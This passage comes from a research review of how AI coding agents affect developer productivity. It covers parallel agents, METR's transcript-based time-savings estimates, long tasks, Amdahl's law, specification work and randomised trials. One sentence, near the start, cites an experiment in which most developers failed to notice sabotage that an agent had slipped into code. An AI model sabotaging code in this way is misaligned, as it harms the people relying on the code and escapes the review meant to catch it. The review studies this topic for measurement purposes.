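| Most agents running at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Agents they felt able to supervise in future | 2.56 | 4.00 |

Throughput rose by 63% (p = 0.003). Participants also reported that they spent less effort keeping track of agents and switched between them less. They completed a ticket roughly every 3.7 minutes without ParallelPilot and every 2.2 minutes with it. That difference of about a minute and a half is the study's closest measure of the time spent on coordination, and it is large for such small tasks. It includes more than switching time, though, because ParallelPilot also wrote the agents' opening instructions, and better instructions may account for some of the gain.

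The experiment had no condition in which developers ran one agent at a time, so it can't show whether parallel work beats sequential work. It also left out code review and merging, where extra agents create extra work. Participants finished more tickets with ParallelPilot, but they did not feel significantly more in control of the agents or more successful at redirecting them.

Coding agents write faster than developers can read. Long and colleagues cite measurements of agents that produced 34 to 47 tokens, or fragments of words, per second, while an adult reads about five. At those rates, three agents together can write about 20 times as much as a developer can read. Developers who run several agents must skip most of the output and decide how much of the rest to check, which adds to the temptation to save time by checking less. Long and colleagues also cite an experiment with more than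 100 developers in which 94% failed to notice sabotage that an agent had slipped into the code.

### METR's transcript study

In February 2026 METR published an attempt to measure time savings in a way that allows for overlapping tasks. The researcher collected 5,305 Claude Code transcripts, the records of what users typed and what the agent did, which seven of METR's technical staff had produced in January. For each person and day the study calculates:

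time savings factor = estimated hours without AI ÷ hours spent working with AI

The researcher calculated the hours with AI by dividing the day into ten-minute windows and counting those in which the person typed at least one message. Each window counted once, even if the person typed into several sessions, so an hour shared between two tasks counted as one hour.

The windows are a rough measure of active human time. A single short message counts as ten minutes of work, which makes AI look slower, but half an hour spent reading the agent's code without typing isn't counted, which makes AI look faster.

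An AI judge estimated how many hours the work would have taken without AI. GPT-4o summarised the agent's actions and kept the code changes in full. GPT-5 then estimated how long an experienced engineer who knew the project would have needed to produce the same successful results, with no credit for failed attempts, abandoned ideas or time spent setting up agents. METR checked the judge's estimates against 34 made by its staff, 26 of them for the staff member's own transcripts. The judge's estimates were typically within a factor of two to three of the staff estimates. That is accurate enough to distinguish a tenfold saving from no saving, but not a threefold saving from a fourfold one.

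| Staff member | Average main agents running | Hours with Claude Code per active day | Time savings factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.32 | 11.3 | 11.6 |
| B | 1.52 | 4.1 | 6.3 |
| C | 1.40 | 3.9 | 5.1 |
| D | 1.17 | 2.0 | 3.9 |
| E | 1.19 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| F | 1.26 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| G | 1.05 | 1.3 | 2.1 |

Allowing for day-to-day variation, the factors range from about 1.5 to about 13. The researcher calls them a soft upper bound on how much more productive AI made these people. One reason is that the judge probably overestimated the time without AI. Its estimate was longer than the human's in most of the 34 comparisons. It tended to count a task as successful if the user left without complaining, and because it saw each transcript separately, it could count work that the user undid in a later session. The staff were also specialists who would have done many of these tasks faster than a typical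 experienced engineer. When several of them estimated their own savings for a few days, every estimate was lower than the one from the transcripts.

The factors also cover only the work that people chose to do with Claude Code, some of which they would not have done without it. Someone who codes four times as fast for four hours and spends another four in meetings does work that would take 4 × 4 + 4 = 20 hours without AI in an eight-hour day, an overall gain of 2.5 times. The bound is soft because the other half of the day might include work that AI also speeds up, perhaps by more than four times, although the researcher thinks this unlikely for these staff.

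Staff member A's result shows why caution is necessary, since an average of 11.3 hours a day at a factor of 11.6 implies about 131 hours of ordinary engineering every day. One of A's transcripts had a factor of 196. A had sent two messages asking an agent to evaluate 23 software tools against a specification, and the judge estimated that the work would take 785 minutes without AI. An engineer might well need that long to evaluate 23 tools, but without an agent they might have looked at only three or four.

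### Concurrency and time saved

Staff member A ran the most agents and had the highest factor. Across all seven people, days with more agents tended to have higher factors. The researcher believes working in parallel may have added substantially to the savings but says the data can't establish this.

A also wrote detailed plans and instructions for checking the results, which let some agents run for one to three hours or more without help. Such plans could save time even with a single agent. Suitable tasks may also explain both the high factor and the large number of agents, because an agent that can handle a long task alone leaves its user free to start another. Among D, E and F, the pattern is reversed, with F running the most agents and saving the least time, though the differences are small.

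As a rough estimate from the throughput model, raising the average number of concurrent agents from G's 1.05 to A's 2.32 could multiply output by about 2.2 if each agent did equally useful work. But A's time savings factor is 5.5 times G's. The rest of the difference must come from other factors, such as longer unattended runs, different tasks or errors by the judge.

The number of agents running can also be misleading. A sometimes used a loop that repeatedly feeds an agent the same instructions, which METR notes can keep the agent running after it has nothing useful left to do. Agents can also launch sub-agents, which add to the total without necessarily speeding up the work. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026) describes a run in which the agent Kimi Code had to rebuild a program that highlights log files. It assigned 17 sub-agents to investigate how the program behaved but none to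 write the new version, so the writing, which determined when the task would be finished, still happened in sequence.

METR's earlier randomised trial had developers work on one task at a time, and the researcher concludes that this design may understate what AI can do. Future trials could let participants work on several tasks at once, or set tasks large enough to divide among agents. Experimenters would then need to compare how much accepted work each person finishes in a fixed period, as Long and colleagues did with tickets per minute. A period of 20 minutes is too short for agents that run for hours.

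## Work that lasts for days

For their 2024 trial, Google's researchers wanted a task that most of the company's back-end engineers might meet in their daily work. A participant also had to be able to finish it alone in a single block of time, which they took to mean less than two and a half hours. *Creating benchmarkable components to measure the quality of AI-enhanced developer tools* (Paradis, Murillo and colleagues, 2025) describes how they made the task fit. They watched engineers attempt it in a laboratory for 90 minutes, with another engineer on call to answer questions and help adjust the task. The first version was impossible to complete in that time, so they cut it down and kept revising until three people in a row finished within 90 minutes without the researcher's help, which took eight sessions.

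Such a rule excludes tasks in which people misread the instructions, struggle with a build error or need to ask a colleague. These all happen in ordinary work, and AI could shorten or lengthen them.

### Why longer tasks are hard to test

The Google researchers were already asking each participant for up to four hours, including surveys, and judged a second coding task impractical. Money is another limit, and statistical power makes it tighter. Power is the chance that a trial detects an effect that really exists. When researchers analyse the logarithm of time, a standard approximation for the number of people they need is

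people per group ≈ 16 × σ² ÷ β²

Here σ is the spread in log time between people in the same group, β is the effect of AI on log time, and the 16 gives an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% threshold. The confidence interval from the Google trial implies a σ of about 0.66, and the estimate of β was −0.24. With these values, the formula gives about 120 people per group, or 240 in all, compared with the 96 in the trial.

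A trial with 240 people takes 480 hours of work if each person spends two hours on a task, and 9,600 hours if each spends a working week. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers in METR's second study earned $50 an hour. At that rate, paying the participants would cost $24,000 for the two-hour tasks and $480,000 for the week-long ones. Keeping the total at 480 hours would leave room for only 12 people doing week-long tasks. A trial that small could reliably detect only a cut in time of about two-thirds or more, assuming that times on long tasks vary between people as much, in proportion, as times on short ones.

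Fatigue also makes finishers' average times harder to compare, because people slow down in the sixth hour of a session, with or without AI, and more of them give up.

### What a session of two hours leaves out

Real work often involves waiting for other people. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, analysed 300 million work events, such as code changes and calendar entries, from 718 firms that adopted AI at different times. Coding productivity rose, but after firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and a larger share of code changes needed revision. Suppose a change takes 8 hours to write and 16 to get through review. Halving the writing time cuts the total by only 17%, from 24 hours to 20, and if review then takes 20 hours, the total is back to 24. Leaving out the wait therefore overstates how much sooner AI gets features to users. It matters less for estimates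 of labour cost, although somebody has to do the extra reviewing.

Ignoring errors that surface later probably also makes AI look better than it is. Code written by hand has hidden errors too, so the bias comes only from any additional errors in code written with AI. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), 59 computer science students used either a coding agent or a chatbot to complete a task and then extend it. The agent's users were more productive at first but understood their code less, which made it harder to extend. They sent half as many prompts as the chatbot users in the first task (5.8 against 11.6 on average) but more in the second (6.8 against 4.7). Timing only the first task would have captured the gain and missed the later difficulty. Both groups used AI, however, so the study can't show how either would compare with people working without it. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026)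 looked at software projects that adopted agents and found meaningful gains in speed only where AI was new to the project, while code complexity and automatic warnings rose whether or not AI was new.

It is unknown whether AI tools speed up or slow down work that resumes after a break. A developer who delegated code to an agent on Monday may not know on Thursday why it looks as it does, but might have remembered after writing it by hand. However, an agent can read the project and summarise it in minutes, which would save the developer some of the rereading.

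The effect of AI tools when requirements change is just as uncertain. If a customer changes their mind on the third day, an agent can make the rewrite much less work. But a developer who let the agent make the early decisions may no longer know which parts of the code depend on the old requirement. A trial with a fixed goal doesn't measure either effect.

Participants in a short session with unfamiliar code also spend much of their time finding their way around. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the regular maintainers to fix issues in METR's own code. If AI helps most with orientation, its advantage should shrink as developers get to know a project, so a first session would overstate how much it helps a week later.

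Inexperience with the tool has the opposite effect. Participants in the web server trial watched a one-minute video about Copilot before starting, and the students who tried OpenHands had never used an agent. If people improve with practice, such trials understate how much AI helps regular users. *Agentic AI in the Software Development Lifecycle* (2026) reports that experienced users of Claude are substantially more successful than newcomers. Some of that gap may be a selection effect, since people who get little from a tool tend to stop using it. Selection may also explain some of the difference in *Evolving with AI* (2026), where the number of characters developers typed rose by 587 a month among AI users and by 75 among non-users. To separate learning from selection, researchers have to assign the tool at random and track participants over time.

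### "Dear Diary": three weeks with Copilot

In *Dear Diary*, Butler, Suh and colleagues (2024) studied the use of GitHub Copilot at a large software company, when many of its engineers had not yet tried the tool. They invited 10,000 randomly chosen engineers, and 228 entered the study. The researchers randomly assigned those new to Copilot either to use it for three weeks or to avoid all AI coding tools. A third group, who already used Copilot, continued to do so. Participants received a short diary form every day and returned 1,235 in all. The researchers also collected automatic records of coding activity for the three weeks and for the six weeks before.

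The researchers compared the groups by difference-in-differences, which subtracts the control group's change over time from the change among the new Copilot users. None of the six measures showed a significant effect. The difference was 0.1 for pull requests (p = 0.9) and −21 minutes for time spent in development tools (p = 0.6). Yet 84% of participants reported positive changes in how they worked.

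The null result is weak evidence that Copilot made no difference. Only 106 people remained in the final analysis of beliefs, of whom 35 were new Copilot users and 29 were controls. A quarter of the control group had tried AI tools anyway, and a quarter of the Copilot group had never used them. Excluding these people compares actual users with non-users, but it undoes part of the random assignment. Women made up 10 of the 35 remaining Copilot users and 3 of the 29 controls. Butler and colleagues suggest that the group may have been too small to reveal a change, but this is hard to reconcile with the statistical power of 1.0, or near certainty of detection, that their paper lists for four of the six measures.

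Developers also spend only part of a three-week period programming. Participants wrote of days lost to meetings, planning and being on call, and those with access to AI reported using it in 56% of their diaries. Earlier studies cited by Butler and colleagues found that developers spend between 11% and 21% of their time coding, which would be 13 to 25 hours over fifteen eight-hour days. The researchers think this may have been too little for people to become proficient. They cite research on another Microsoft AI product, whose users needed about 11 weeks, at 11 minutes a day, before they reported being more productive. They recommend trials of six months to a year.

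### Two focus days, eight weeks apart

*Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?*, the study whose first day produced so many unfinished tasks, also had a second day. Four engineers at AKE Technologies, a German company that programs industrial robots, spent both days on tasks that their team lead had taken from real projects. They had 7 to 14 years of experience with the robot software. On each day, every engineer did three tasks with an agent and three without. They swapped on the second day, so each engineer did each type of task once with the agent and once without. In the eight weeks between the two days, they were free to use the agent in their normal work.

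One engineer missed the second day. The published results for the other three give a like-for-like comparison of tasks finished within the time limit.

| | First day | Second day |
|---|---|---|
| With the agent | 2 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| Without AI | 7 of 9 | 5 of 9 |

The quality of the agent-assisted work improved with practice, at least in part, although completion did not. An automatic checker found 25 violations of the company's programming standards in the agent-assisted solutions on the first day and 16 on the second, and the share of solutions without violations rose from 2 of 10 to 5 of 8. The team lead also rated code quality and readability slightly higher on the second day, though he knew which solutions had involved the agent.

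The researchers changed the agent between the two days, which may explain some of the strong learning curve they describe. On the first day the engineers were supposed to call up prepared skills, such as one for reversing a robot's path, but almost never did. For the second day the researchers gave the agent the programming manual and the task descriptions automatically. An agent given the manual should break fewer rules whoever is using it. With the agent, the time engineers reported spending on thinking about each solution fell from 12.8 minutes on the first day to 8.2 on the second. Without AI it fell by nearly the same amount, from 8.8 to 4.3, so they had probably become used to the tasks.

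The change in the engineers' complaints is a firmer sign of learning. On the first day they disliked typing commands into a terminal, but nobody mentioned it after the second day. Throughout the eight weeks, however, they kept asking the agent to make even trivial changes, such as adding a comma. It regenerated large stretches of code each time and eventually drifted away from solutions that had been nearly right.

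We can learn little from these results about the best agents of late 2026. Customer confidentiality ruled out cloud services, so the engineers used Claude Code with GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight model small enough to run on the company's single AI chip. The tasks also had time limits of 30 to 60 minutes and were spread over two months. This design can show whether engineers improve with practice, but not how AI affects a long piece of work.

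### Longer studies in 2026

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that came closer to a full day's work. Participants had eight hours of active human time to make an AI fine-tuning script run as fast as possible. They were randomly assigned to work with either Anthropic's Opus 4.6 or its newer model Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

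The design avoids several problems with measuring completion time. The task has no set endpoint, so nobody fails to finish, and an agent can run for a long time without using up the participant's hours. All participants had AI, though, so the 1.8 measures the advantage of one model over another. Making a script faster is also an unusually clear goal, and a result from one such task may not apply to projects where people disagree about what to build.

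Observational studies cover much longer periods but have trouble keeping the tool constant. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) follows a company with several hundred engineers over two years. The company dropped the AI code editor Cursor, took up Claude Code and saw three new Anthropic models arrive, two of them widely regarded as large advances, so an average over the whole period would not describe any one of these tools. Longer studies also disagree with each other. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026) reviews workplace experiments whose results range from no significant change in merged pull requests to a significant rise. It also reviews a two-year study of 39 developers at one company, which found no change in how many commits they made after adopting AI.

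### When the agent can do a day's work

A trial with a two-hour task limit leaves out the longer work on which AI agents might save the most time. This limit mattered less when the tools could only complete a line or a function. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes agents that carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports a METR update from November in which the best models finish tasks that take people about a working week.

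Whether long tasks really show larger savings depends on how often the agent succeeds. Kwa and colleagues model the chance of success as

p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

where t is the time a human expert needs, h is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. In their 2025 data, the length at which models succeeded 80% of the time was roughly five times shorter than h, which makes b about 0.86. If h is now 40 hours and the slope has stayed the same, an agent succeeds on 93% of two-hour tasks and 69% of 16-hour tasks.

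Suppose a developer spends 15 minutes on instructions, plus a tenth of the original task time on checking. When the agent fails, the developer has to redo some of the task by hand. The table shows the resulting speedup.

| Share of a failed task redone by hand | Two-hour task | Two-day task (16 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3.4 times | 2.3 times |
| Half | 3.8 times | 3.7 times |
| A quarter | 4.1 times | 5.2 times |

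The assumptions are invented, but they show why a short trial can't be used to measure the gain on long work. A two-hour trial overstates that gain if failed attempts are worthless, and understates it if developers can rescue most of a failed attempt.

Developers do rescue many attempts. At OpenAI, more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks on which agents succeeded had needed at least one human intervention. Agents are also less reliable at real work than benchmarks imply. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of multi-hour research tasks without help and failed on 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running trained models). In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares OpenAI's and Google's internal figures with estimates extrapolated from METR's benchmark. At an 80% success rate, the estimated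 task lengths are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. If h for ordinary work is nearer to a few hours than to 40, many two-day tasks will fail, and the savings will depend mostly on how much people can salvage.

### Are long tasks chains of short ones?

A defender of short trials could argue that a week of programming is just a series of 20 two-hour tasks. If a tool halves the time each task takes, it also halves the time for the week's work, so testing it on one task would be enough.

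Short trials can be enough to measure some long jobs. An engineer who has to make the same small change in 200 files is doing a short task 200 times, so a trial on a few of the files would give a fair estimate for the rest. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* counts solving 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could share the work. The robotics engineers' best task with the agent was similar, a large set of nearly identical movement routines between given points.

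METR's example of a truly long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. Nobody can list the pieces of such a job in advance, so an experimenter can't sample one of them. METR's 2025 trial capped tasks at two hours, and any work developers did to split larger jobs to fit that limit was part of the job too.

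Agents' performance also doesn't decline evenly as tasks get longer. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly changes between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, then climbs steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. An experimenter who tested 5-minute and 25-minute tasks would see almost no decline and might wrongly expect the same at 5 hours.

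Even when a long job is just a series of shorter pieces, an agent is less likely to get the whole job right than any one piece. If it succeeds at 93% of two-hour pieces, and the pieces are independent, it gets all eight pieces of a two-day job right only 56% of the time. A developer who checks after every piece can stop an error from spreading, but has to come back to the work eight times.

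## Planning and specification before the task begins

In a timed trial, the researchers do part of the developer's job before timing starts. They choose the problem, write the requirements, set the scope, often settle the design, and decide how to tell whether the solution works. Both groups start with this work already done, so the trial measures how much AI speeds up the remaining work.

### What a pre-defined task supplies

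In one bug-fixing task from Chen and colleagues' comparison of Copilot and OpenHands, two components of the machine-learning library scikit-learn displayed an unhelpful label instead of their settings. The task description named both components, gave the commands that reproduced the bug and showed the exact text that should appear. Before the task began, somebody had noticed the problem, judged it worth fixing and worked out the right result. Chen and colleagues also picked bugs with fairly short descriptions so that participants wouldn't spend long working out what to do.

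Participants typically pasted this text straight into the chat, whichever tool they were using. A few found that Copilot needed more detail than the text gave. For the others, the researchers had in effect written the first prompt, so it took participants almost no time. When nobody has thought a request through, writing the first prompt could take longer than everything after it.

*Towards an AI Software Factory for Data Systems* (Pavlenko, Crivat and colleagues, 2026) gives "Make the service faster" as an example of an ambiguous goal. Before writing any code, somebody has to choose a measure, such as how long a database query takes, and decide what must not get worse in exchange, such as cost. They then have to find the slow parts of the program, pick one that is worth the effort and risk, and build a test that would reveal an improvement. A trial that asked participants to speed up one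 named function would begin after all this work was done.

### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out that extra processors speed up only the part of a program that can use them. The same arithmetic applies to a software project in which AI speeds up only some of the work:

overall speedup = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the total time that the affected work took before AI, and s is how many times faster that work becomes. Suppose a project takes 100 hours without AI, with 30 spent on planning, 40 on implementation and 30 on everything else. If AI doubles the speed of implementation, those 40 hours become 20 and the project takes 80 hours, an overall speedup of 1.25 times. If implementation took no time, the project would still take 60 hours, so the overall speedup cannot exceed about 1.67 times.

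The formula holds the rest of the work constant, but agents may need more detailed specifications than a colleague would. If planning grows by a fifth, from 30 hours to 36, the project takes 86 hours and the speedup falls to 1.16. Planning would have to grow by two-thirds, to 50 hours, to cancel the gain.

*Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), a paper on AI in chip design, gives a more extreme example. If engineers spend 20% of their time generating design code, a tool that makes this step 20 times faster makes the whole job only 1.235 times faster. The paper warns against treating such calculations as evidence against large gains from AI. Agents may also speed up specification, debugging and checking, which raises p, the share of the work that gets faster, and real work doesn't proceed strictly one stage after another.

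The table shows how the effect on planning changes the result for the 100-hour project. Implementation is twice as fast in every row, and the remaining 30 hours stay the same.

| Planning with AI takes | Planning hours | Total hours | Overall speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds longer | 50 | 100 | 1.00 |
| A fifth longer | 36 | 86 | 1.16 |
| The same time | 30 | 80 | 1.25 |
| Half the time | 15 | 65 | 1.54 |
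| A quarter of the time | 7.5 | 57.5 | 1.74 |

A manager who expects projects to take half the time because AI doubled speed in a trial is too optimistic in every row of the table. Applying Amdahl's law to implementation alone gives an overall speedup of 1.25, which is too high if AI makes planning longer and too low if it makes planning shorter. Leaving planning out of a trial can therefore bias a forecast in either direction, and to tell which, we need to know how much time planning takes and how AI changes it.

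### How developers divide their time

In *Time Warp*, Kumar, Goel and colleagues (2025) asked developers at Microsoft how many hours they had spent on each of 16 activities over their last five working days. They invited 6,000 randomly selected developers in India and the United States in June and July 2024, and 484 completed the survey. Meetings and other communication took about 12% of the time, coding new features 11%, debugging 9%, designing new systems 6% and code review 5%.

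These shares are probably medians, not averages, because the five largest activities add up to only 43% and the eleven smaller ones could hardly make up the other 57%. The shares also varied widely between developers. Microsoft was in a security push at the time, which may have made the weeks unusual.

*Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (Brandebusemeyer, Zunic and colleagues, 2026) reports a much higher figure for coding than at Microsoft. Developers at two Californian offices of the software company SAP estimated how they spent their hours in a regular week. The 21 usable answers averaged 29% for writing code, 17% for meetings, 14% for debugging and 10% for running tests. With so few people, the difference could come from the sample as easily as from the company.

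Estimates of how much time developers spend coding differ in large part because researchers count different things as coding. Microsoft, introducing its EngThrive framework for measuring productivity, puts writing new code at roughly 15% of a developer's day across the industry, and hands-on coding together with testing and debugging at 25–30%. *Knowledge Activation* (2026) cites a 2025 survey by JetBrains, a maker of programming tools, in which coding took more than 60% of working time, including work such as debugging and refactoring (tidying code without changing what it does).

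| Where the figure comes from | What counts as coding | Share of time | Overall speedup if coding is twice as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | New features | 11% | 1.06 |
| Microsoft | New code | 15% | 1.08 |
| Microsoft | New code, testing and debugging | 25–30% | 1.14–1.18 |
| Brandebusemeyer and colleagues | Writing code | 29% | 1.17 |
| Brandebusemeyer and colleagues | Writing code, debugging and running tests | 53% | 1.36 |
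| JetBrains | Coding, debugging, refactoring and similar work | over 60% | over 1.43 |

A trial's result applies to the share of developers' time spent on the activities the trial timed. The web server experiment timed participants as they read the starter code, searched the web, and wrote, tested and fixed code. Combining its result with the 11% for new features alone therefore understates how useful AI was.

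Amdahl's law also needs the share of time that coding took before AI. In the 100-hour project, coding falls from 40 of 100 hours to 20 of 80, so its share drops from 40% to 25%. A researcher who surveyed the team afterwards and put 25% into the formula would get a speedup of 1.14, not the true 1.25. This is a problem for recent surveys, since the SAP developers had typically been using generative AI for 6 to 12 months. In screen recordings that Becker and colleagues labelled by hand, developers who could use AI spent a smaller share of their time coding and searching for information, and more of it prompting, reviewing and waiting.

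None of these surveys gives a single figure for planning. In the list that Kumar and colleagues used, planning would be split among design, documentation, task management and meetings. Surveys of developers also miss the planning that product managers and designers do. The 30% in the worked example is therefore an assumption, and a team that builds new products may spend far more time on planning than a team that fixes bugs.

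### Specifications for coding agents

A colleague who gets an incomplete request will often ask a question, but a coding agent may fill the gap with its own assumptions and return code that looks right, according to *The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development* (2026). One practitioner reported that their team writes "must" and avoids "should" because an agent might treat "should" as optional. The framework has 40 practices for making expectations explicit.

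In spec-driven development, developers have a written specification, a plan and a list of tasks ready before the agent writes any code. In *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026) studied how people do this by interviewing 21 practitioners, eight of whom had built tools for it, and analysing Reddit discussions and 266 active public code repositories. They conclude that the practice moves time, mental effort and computing cost from implementation to planning. One interviewee said that "implementing the actual code is the easiest part right now."

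One team reported on Reddit that starting from a specification took about twice as long as prompting the agent directly and used two to three times as many tokens. After months of use, the team couldn't prove that the code was any better. This single account doesn't separate the agent's time from the developers'. But most of the practitioners whom Agarwal and colleagues studied found that specifications made agents more reliable and reduced later rework, though they couldn't tell how much of the improvement came from better models.

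Most of the human effort in a specification goes into deciding whether it is right. Agents wrote most of the drafts, and people supplied the intent and corrected the result. In public repositories, a typical specification was about 670 words long, which takes a few minutes to read. But most users who hadn't built the tools read specifications only in part or handed the review to another agent. Some of the planning time that AI appears to save may therefore come from people skipping checks.

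Practitioners wrote specifications mainly for large new features and usually skipped them for bugs, small changes and one-off scripts. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that 82% of the specifications in their repositories describe new features. A trial may therefore leave out a great deal of planning effort if participants build a new feature from a finished description, but it leaves out little if they fix a small bug.

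Some practitioners found that they worked out what they wanted by writing the specification. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that much of the benefit may come from this, and less from the document itself. They propose an experiment in which some developers write a specification and give it to the agent, others write one and withhold it, and a third group writes none. If thinking through the goal helps, experimenters who give everyone a clear description also give everyone that benefit, so comparing completion times can't detect it.

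These accounts make it plausible that agents lengthen planning, at least for new features, but they include no measurements of the increase. The one-fifth increase in the worked example could be far off.

### Where AI speeds up planning

Developers also say they plan faster with AI tools. In the August 2026 survey by Choudhuri and colleagues, Microsoft developers mentioned in 35.3% of their answers that they understood or learned things more quickly, such as finding the relevant part of a large codebase. One developer could start work on an unfamiliar codebase within 30 minutes instead of days. Another builds a prototype within a few hours to show the people who asked for the feature, whereas a simple sketch of the screens used to take a few weeks.

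AI can improve planning without shortening it. One respondent used to take the first approach that seemed plausible, but now checks three or four before choosing. Suppose investigating an approach used to take three hours and now takes one. A developer who investigates four approaches instead of one then spends four hours instead of three. Planning takes a third longer, even though each investigation is three times as fast and the choice is probably better.

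Prototyping also combines planning with implementation. *When Code Gets Cheap, Evaluation Gets Scarce* (2026), an experience report, distinguishes requirements that a team can analyse in advance from those it can discover only by experimenting with working software. For the second kind, writing code is part of finding out what to build. A tool that speeds up coding therefore speeds up planning too, and a trial with fixed requirements does not measure that benefit.

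Evidence about earlier tools suggests that developers used AI less for planning than for code. The SAP developers rated how often they used AI from 1 (not at all) to 4 (to a great extent), and averaged 3.18 for writing code but 2.45 for brainstorming. In Stack Overflow's *tell us what you really really do not want to spend time* (2025), which draws on the company's annual survey, 59% of developers who used AI for part of their work used it to write code, and 33% used it to learn about a codebase. Low use doesn't show that AI was unhelpful for planning, and agents that can search a whole project have since become common.

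Choosing what to build remains hard to automate. Pavlenko and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft, observe that even a tenfold improvement in coding brings only modest gains across the whole software development lifecycle. They attribute this partly to ambiguity, because an agent can test code but has no comparable check on whether a feature was worth building. They present an agent named Hotspan that turns a vague goal into measurable targets, uses the software's performance records to find promising places to improve, ranks these by expected benefit against cost and risk, and prepares a benchmark for each. Engineers can correct it after it sets the targets and when it prepares the benchmarks.

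Pavlenko and colleagues report that their full system, which also writes the code and handles some of the later work, was three times as efficient as ordinary coding agents. The result comes from the system's own builders and applies to database software and similar systems, on tasks whose goal a computer can measure. Within those limits, AI can already do much of the planning. For a request such as "make customers happier with the checkout page", developers would first have to decide what to measure.

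### Two preset screens

An experiment from Brazil shows how much ready-made decisions can matter. *Design-System-Aware Development with AI* (Silva, Davila and colleagues, 2026) studied 49 developers at the technology company Zup Innovation, where two of the authors work. Each developer had up to a working day to build two app screens from a detailed picture of the finished design. Specialists checked each part as the developer submitted it and sent it back if it was wrong, while the clock kept running.

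Seven developers worked by hand, 21 used the company's design system (a library of standard buttons, layouts and spacing rules), and the remaining 21 used an in-house AI tool with access to it. The developers worked on web pages (using the Angular toolkit), iPhone apps or Android apps.

| Average minutes | Web | iPhone | Android |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 536 | 593 | 388 |
| Design system | 217 | 374 | 213 |
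| Design system and AI | 164 | 316 | 163 |

Silva and colleagues report that AI cut the time by 47% to 69%, but this compares the AI group with people who had neither AI nor the design system. Compared with the design system alone, AI saved 16% to 24%. Between 78% and 86% of the total saving came from the design system, a stock of design decisions that other people had made in advance. The table doesn't include the time they spent making those decisions.

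The times for working by hand are shaky because they come from two or three people per platform, all in the first of the experiment's two rounds. Two of the averages also exceed the eight-hour limit, and the paper doesn't explain why. The AI group took less time and also delivered more of the design, 96% on average, compared with 85% for the group using the design system and 68% for the group working by hand.

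Silva and colleagues acknowledge that two preset screens leave out refining requirements, connecting the screens to other software, repeated rounds of review and long-term maintenance. Of these, refining requirements comes closest to planning. A picture of a finished screen doesn't settle what the app should show when a payment fails or a customer's name is too long for its box. In ordinary work a developer would have to notice such gaps and ask the designer, and an agent might guess. AI could also help a designer find the gaps before coding starts, so leaving this work out doesn't necessarily make the tool look better than it is.

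### Why experimenters fix the scope first

If developers could decide what to build after learning whether they had AI, the tool could change what they build as well as how long it takes. Suppose researchers ask for a booking page for a small hotel. Developers without AI build a plain form in four hours. Those with AI also take four hours, but add a calendar, reminders and online payment because these now take little extra work. A comparison of completion times would show no effect. The comparison could also overstate AI's benefit if developers with AI accepted the first minimal page the agent produced and finished in one hour.

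Fixing the scope before assigning AI prevents both errors. The researchers learn nothing about planning, but they get a result they can interpret. This is sensible when the question is how fast people can complete work that is already defined.

Experimenters could measure some of the planning they now leave out by giving everyone the same vague request and starting the clock when participants first read it. They would write down in advance what the imaginary hotel needs, have someone play the owner and answer questions, and ask reviewers who don't know who used AI to judge the results. Participants would then all work on the same problem but do their own planning.

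Such a trial would cost more because it would need more participants. People who plan for themselves will build different things, so their completion times will vary more. If the standard deviation of log time were 50% larger than in the Google trial, the trial would need 270 people per group instead of 120, by the earlier formula.

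## When developers bring their own tasks: METR's two trials

Becker and colleagues ran a trial from February to June 2025 in which 16 developers brought 246 of their own tasks from open-source projects. The developers believed that AI had saved them time, but their tasks took 19% longer with it. A follow-up trial with more developers began in August 2025, but METR (2026) considers its results unreliable, mainly because many of the developers no longer wanted to work without AI.

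### Real issues and a coin flip

The developers in the early-2025 trial typically had more than a decade of experience. They had worked on their own project for five years on average and made about 1,500 changes to it. The projects were mature, averaged 1.1 million lines of code, and included scikit-learn and the main compiler for the programming language Haskell.

Each developer listed issues, which are bug reports, feature requests and other work a project needs. For each issue, they forecast how long it would take with and without AI. The researchers then flipped a simulated coin to decide whether the developer could use AI on it. The developers committed to finishing the whole list, in any order.

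On issues where AI was allowed, developers could use any AI tool, or none if they thought it wouldn't help. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in chat window and agent, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. On the other issues they could search the web but couldn't use generative AI, even to complete a line of code.

Developers submitted their work as a pull request, which another developer usually reviewed. The author then made any changes the reviewer wanted, and reported working time before and after the review separately. Someone who worked for two and a half hours over a week, waited three days for a reviewer and then spent 20 minutes on corrections would report a total of two hours and 50 minutes.

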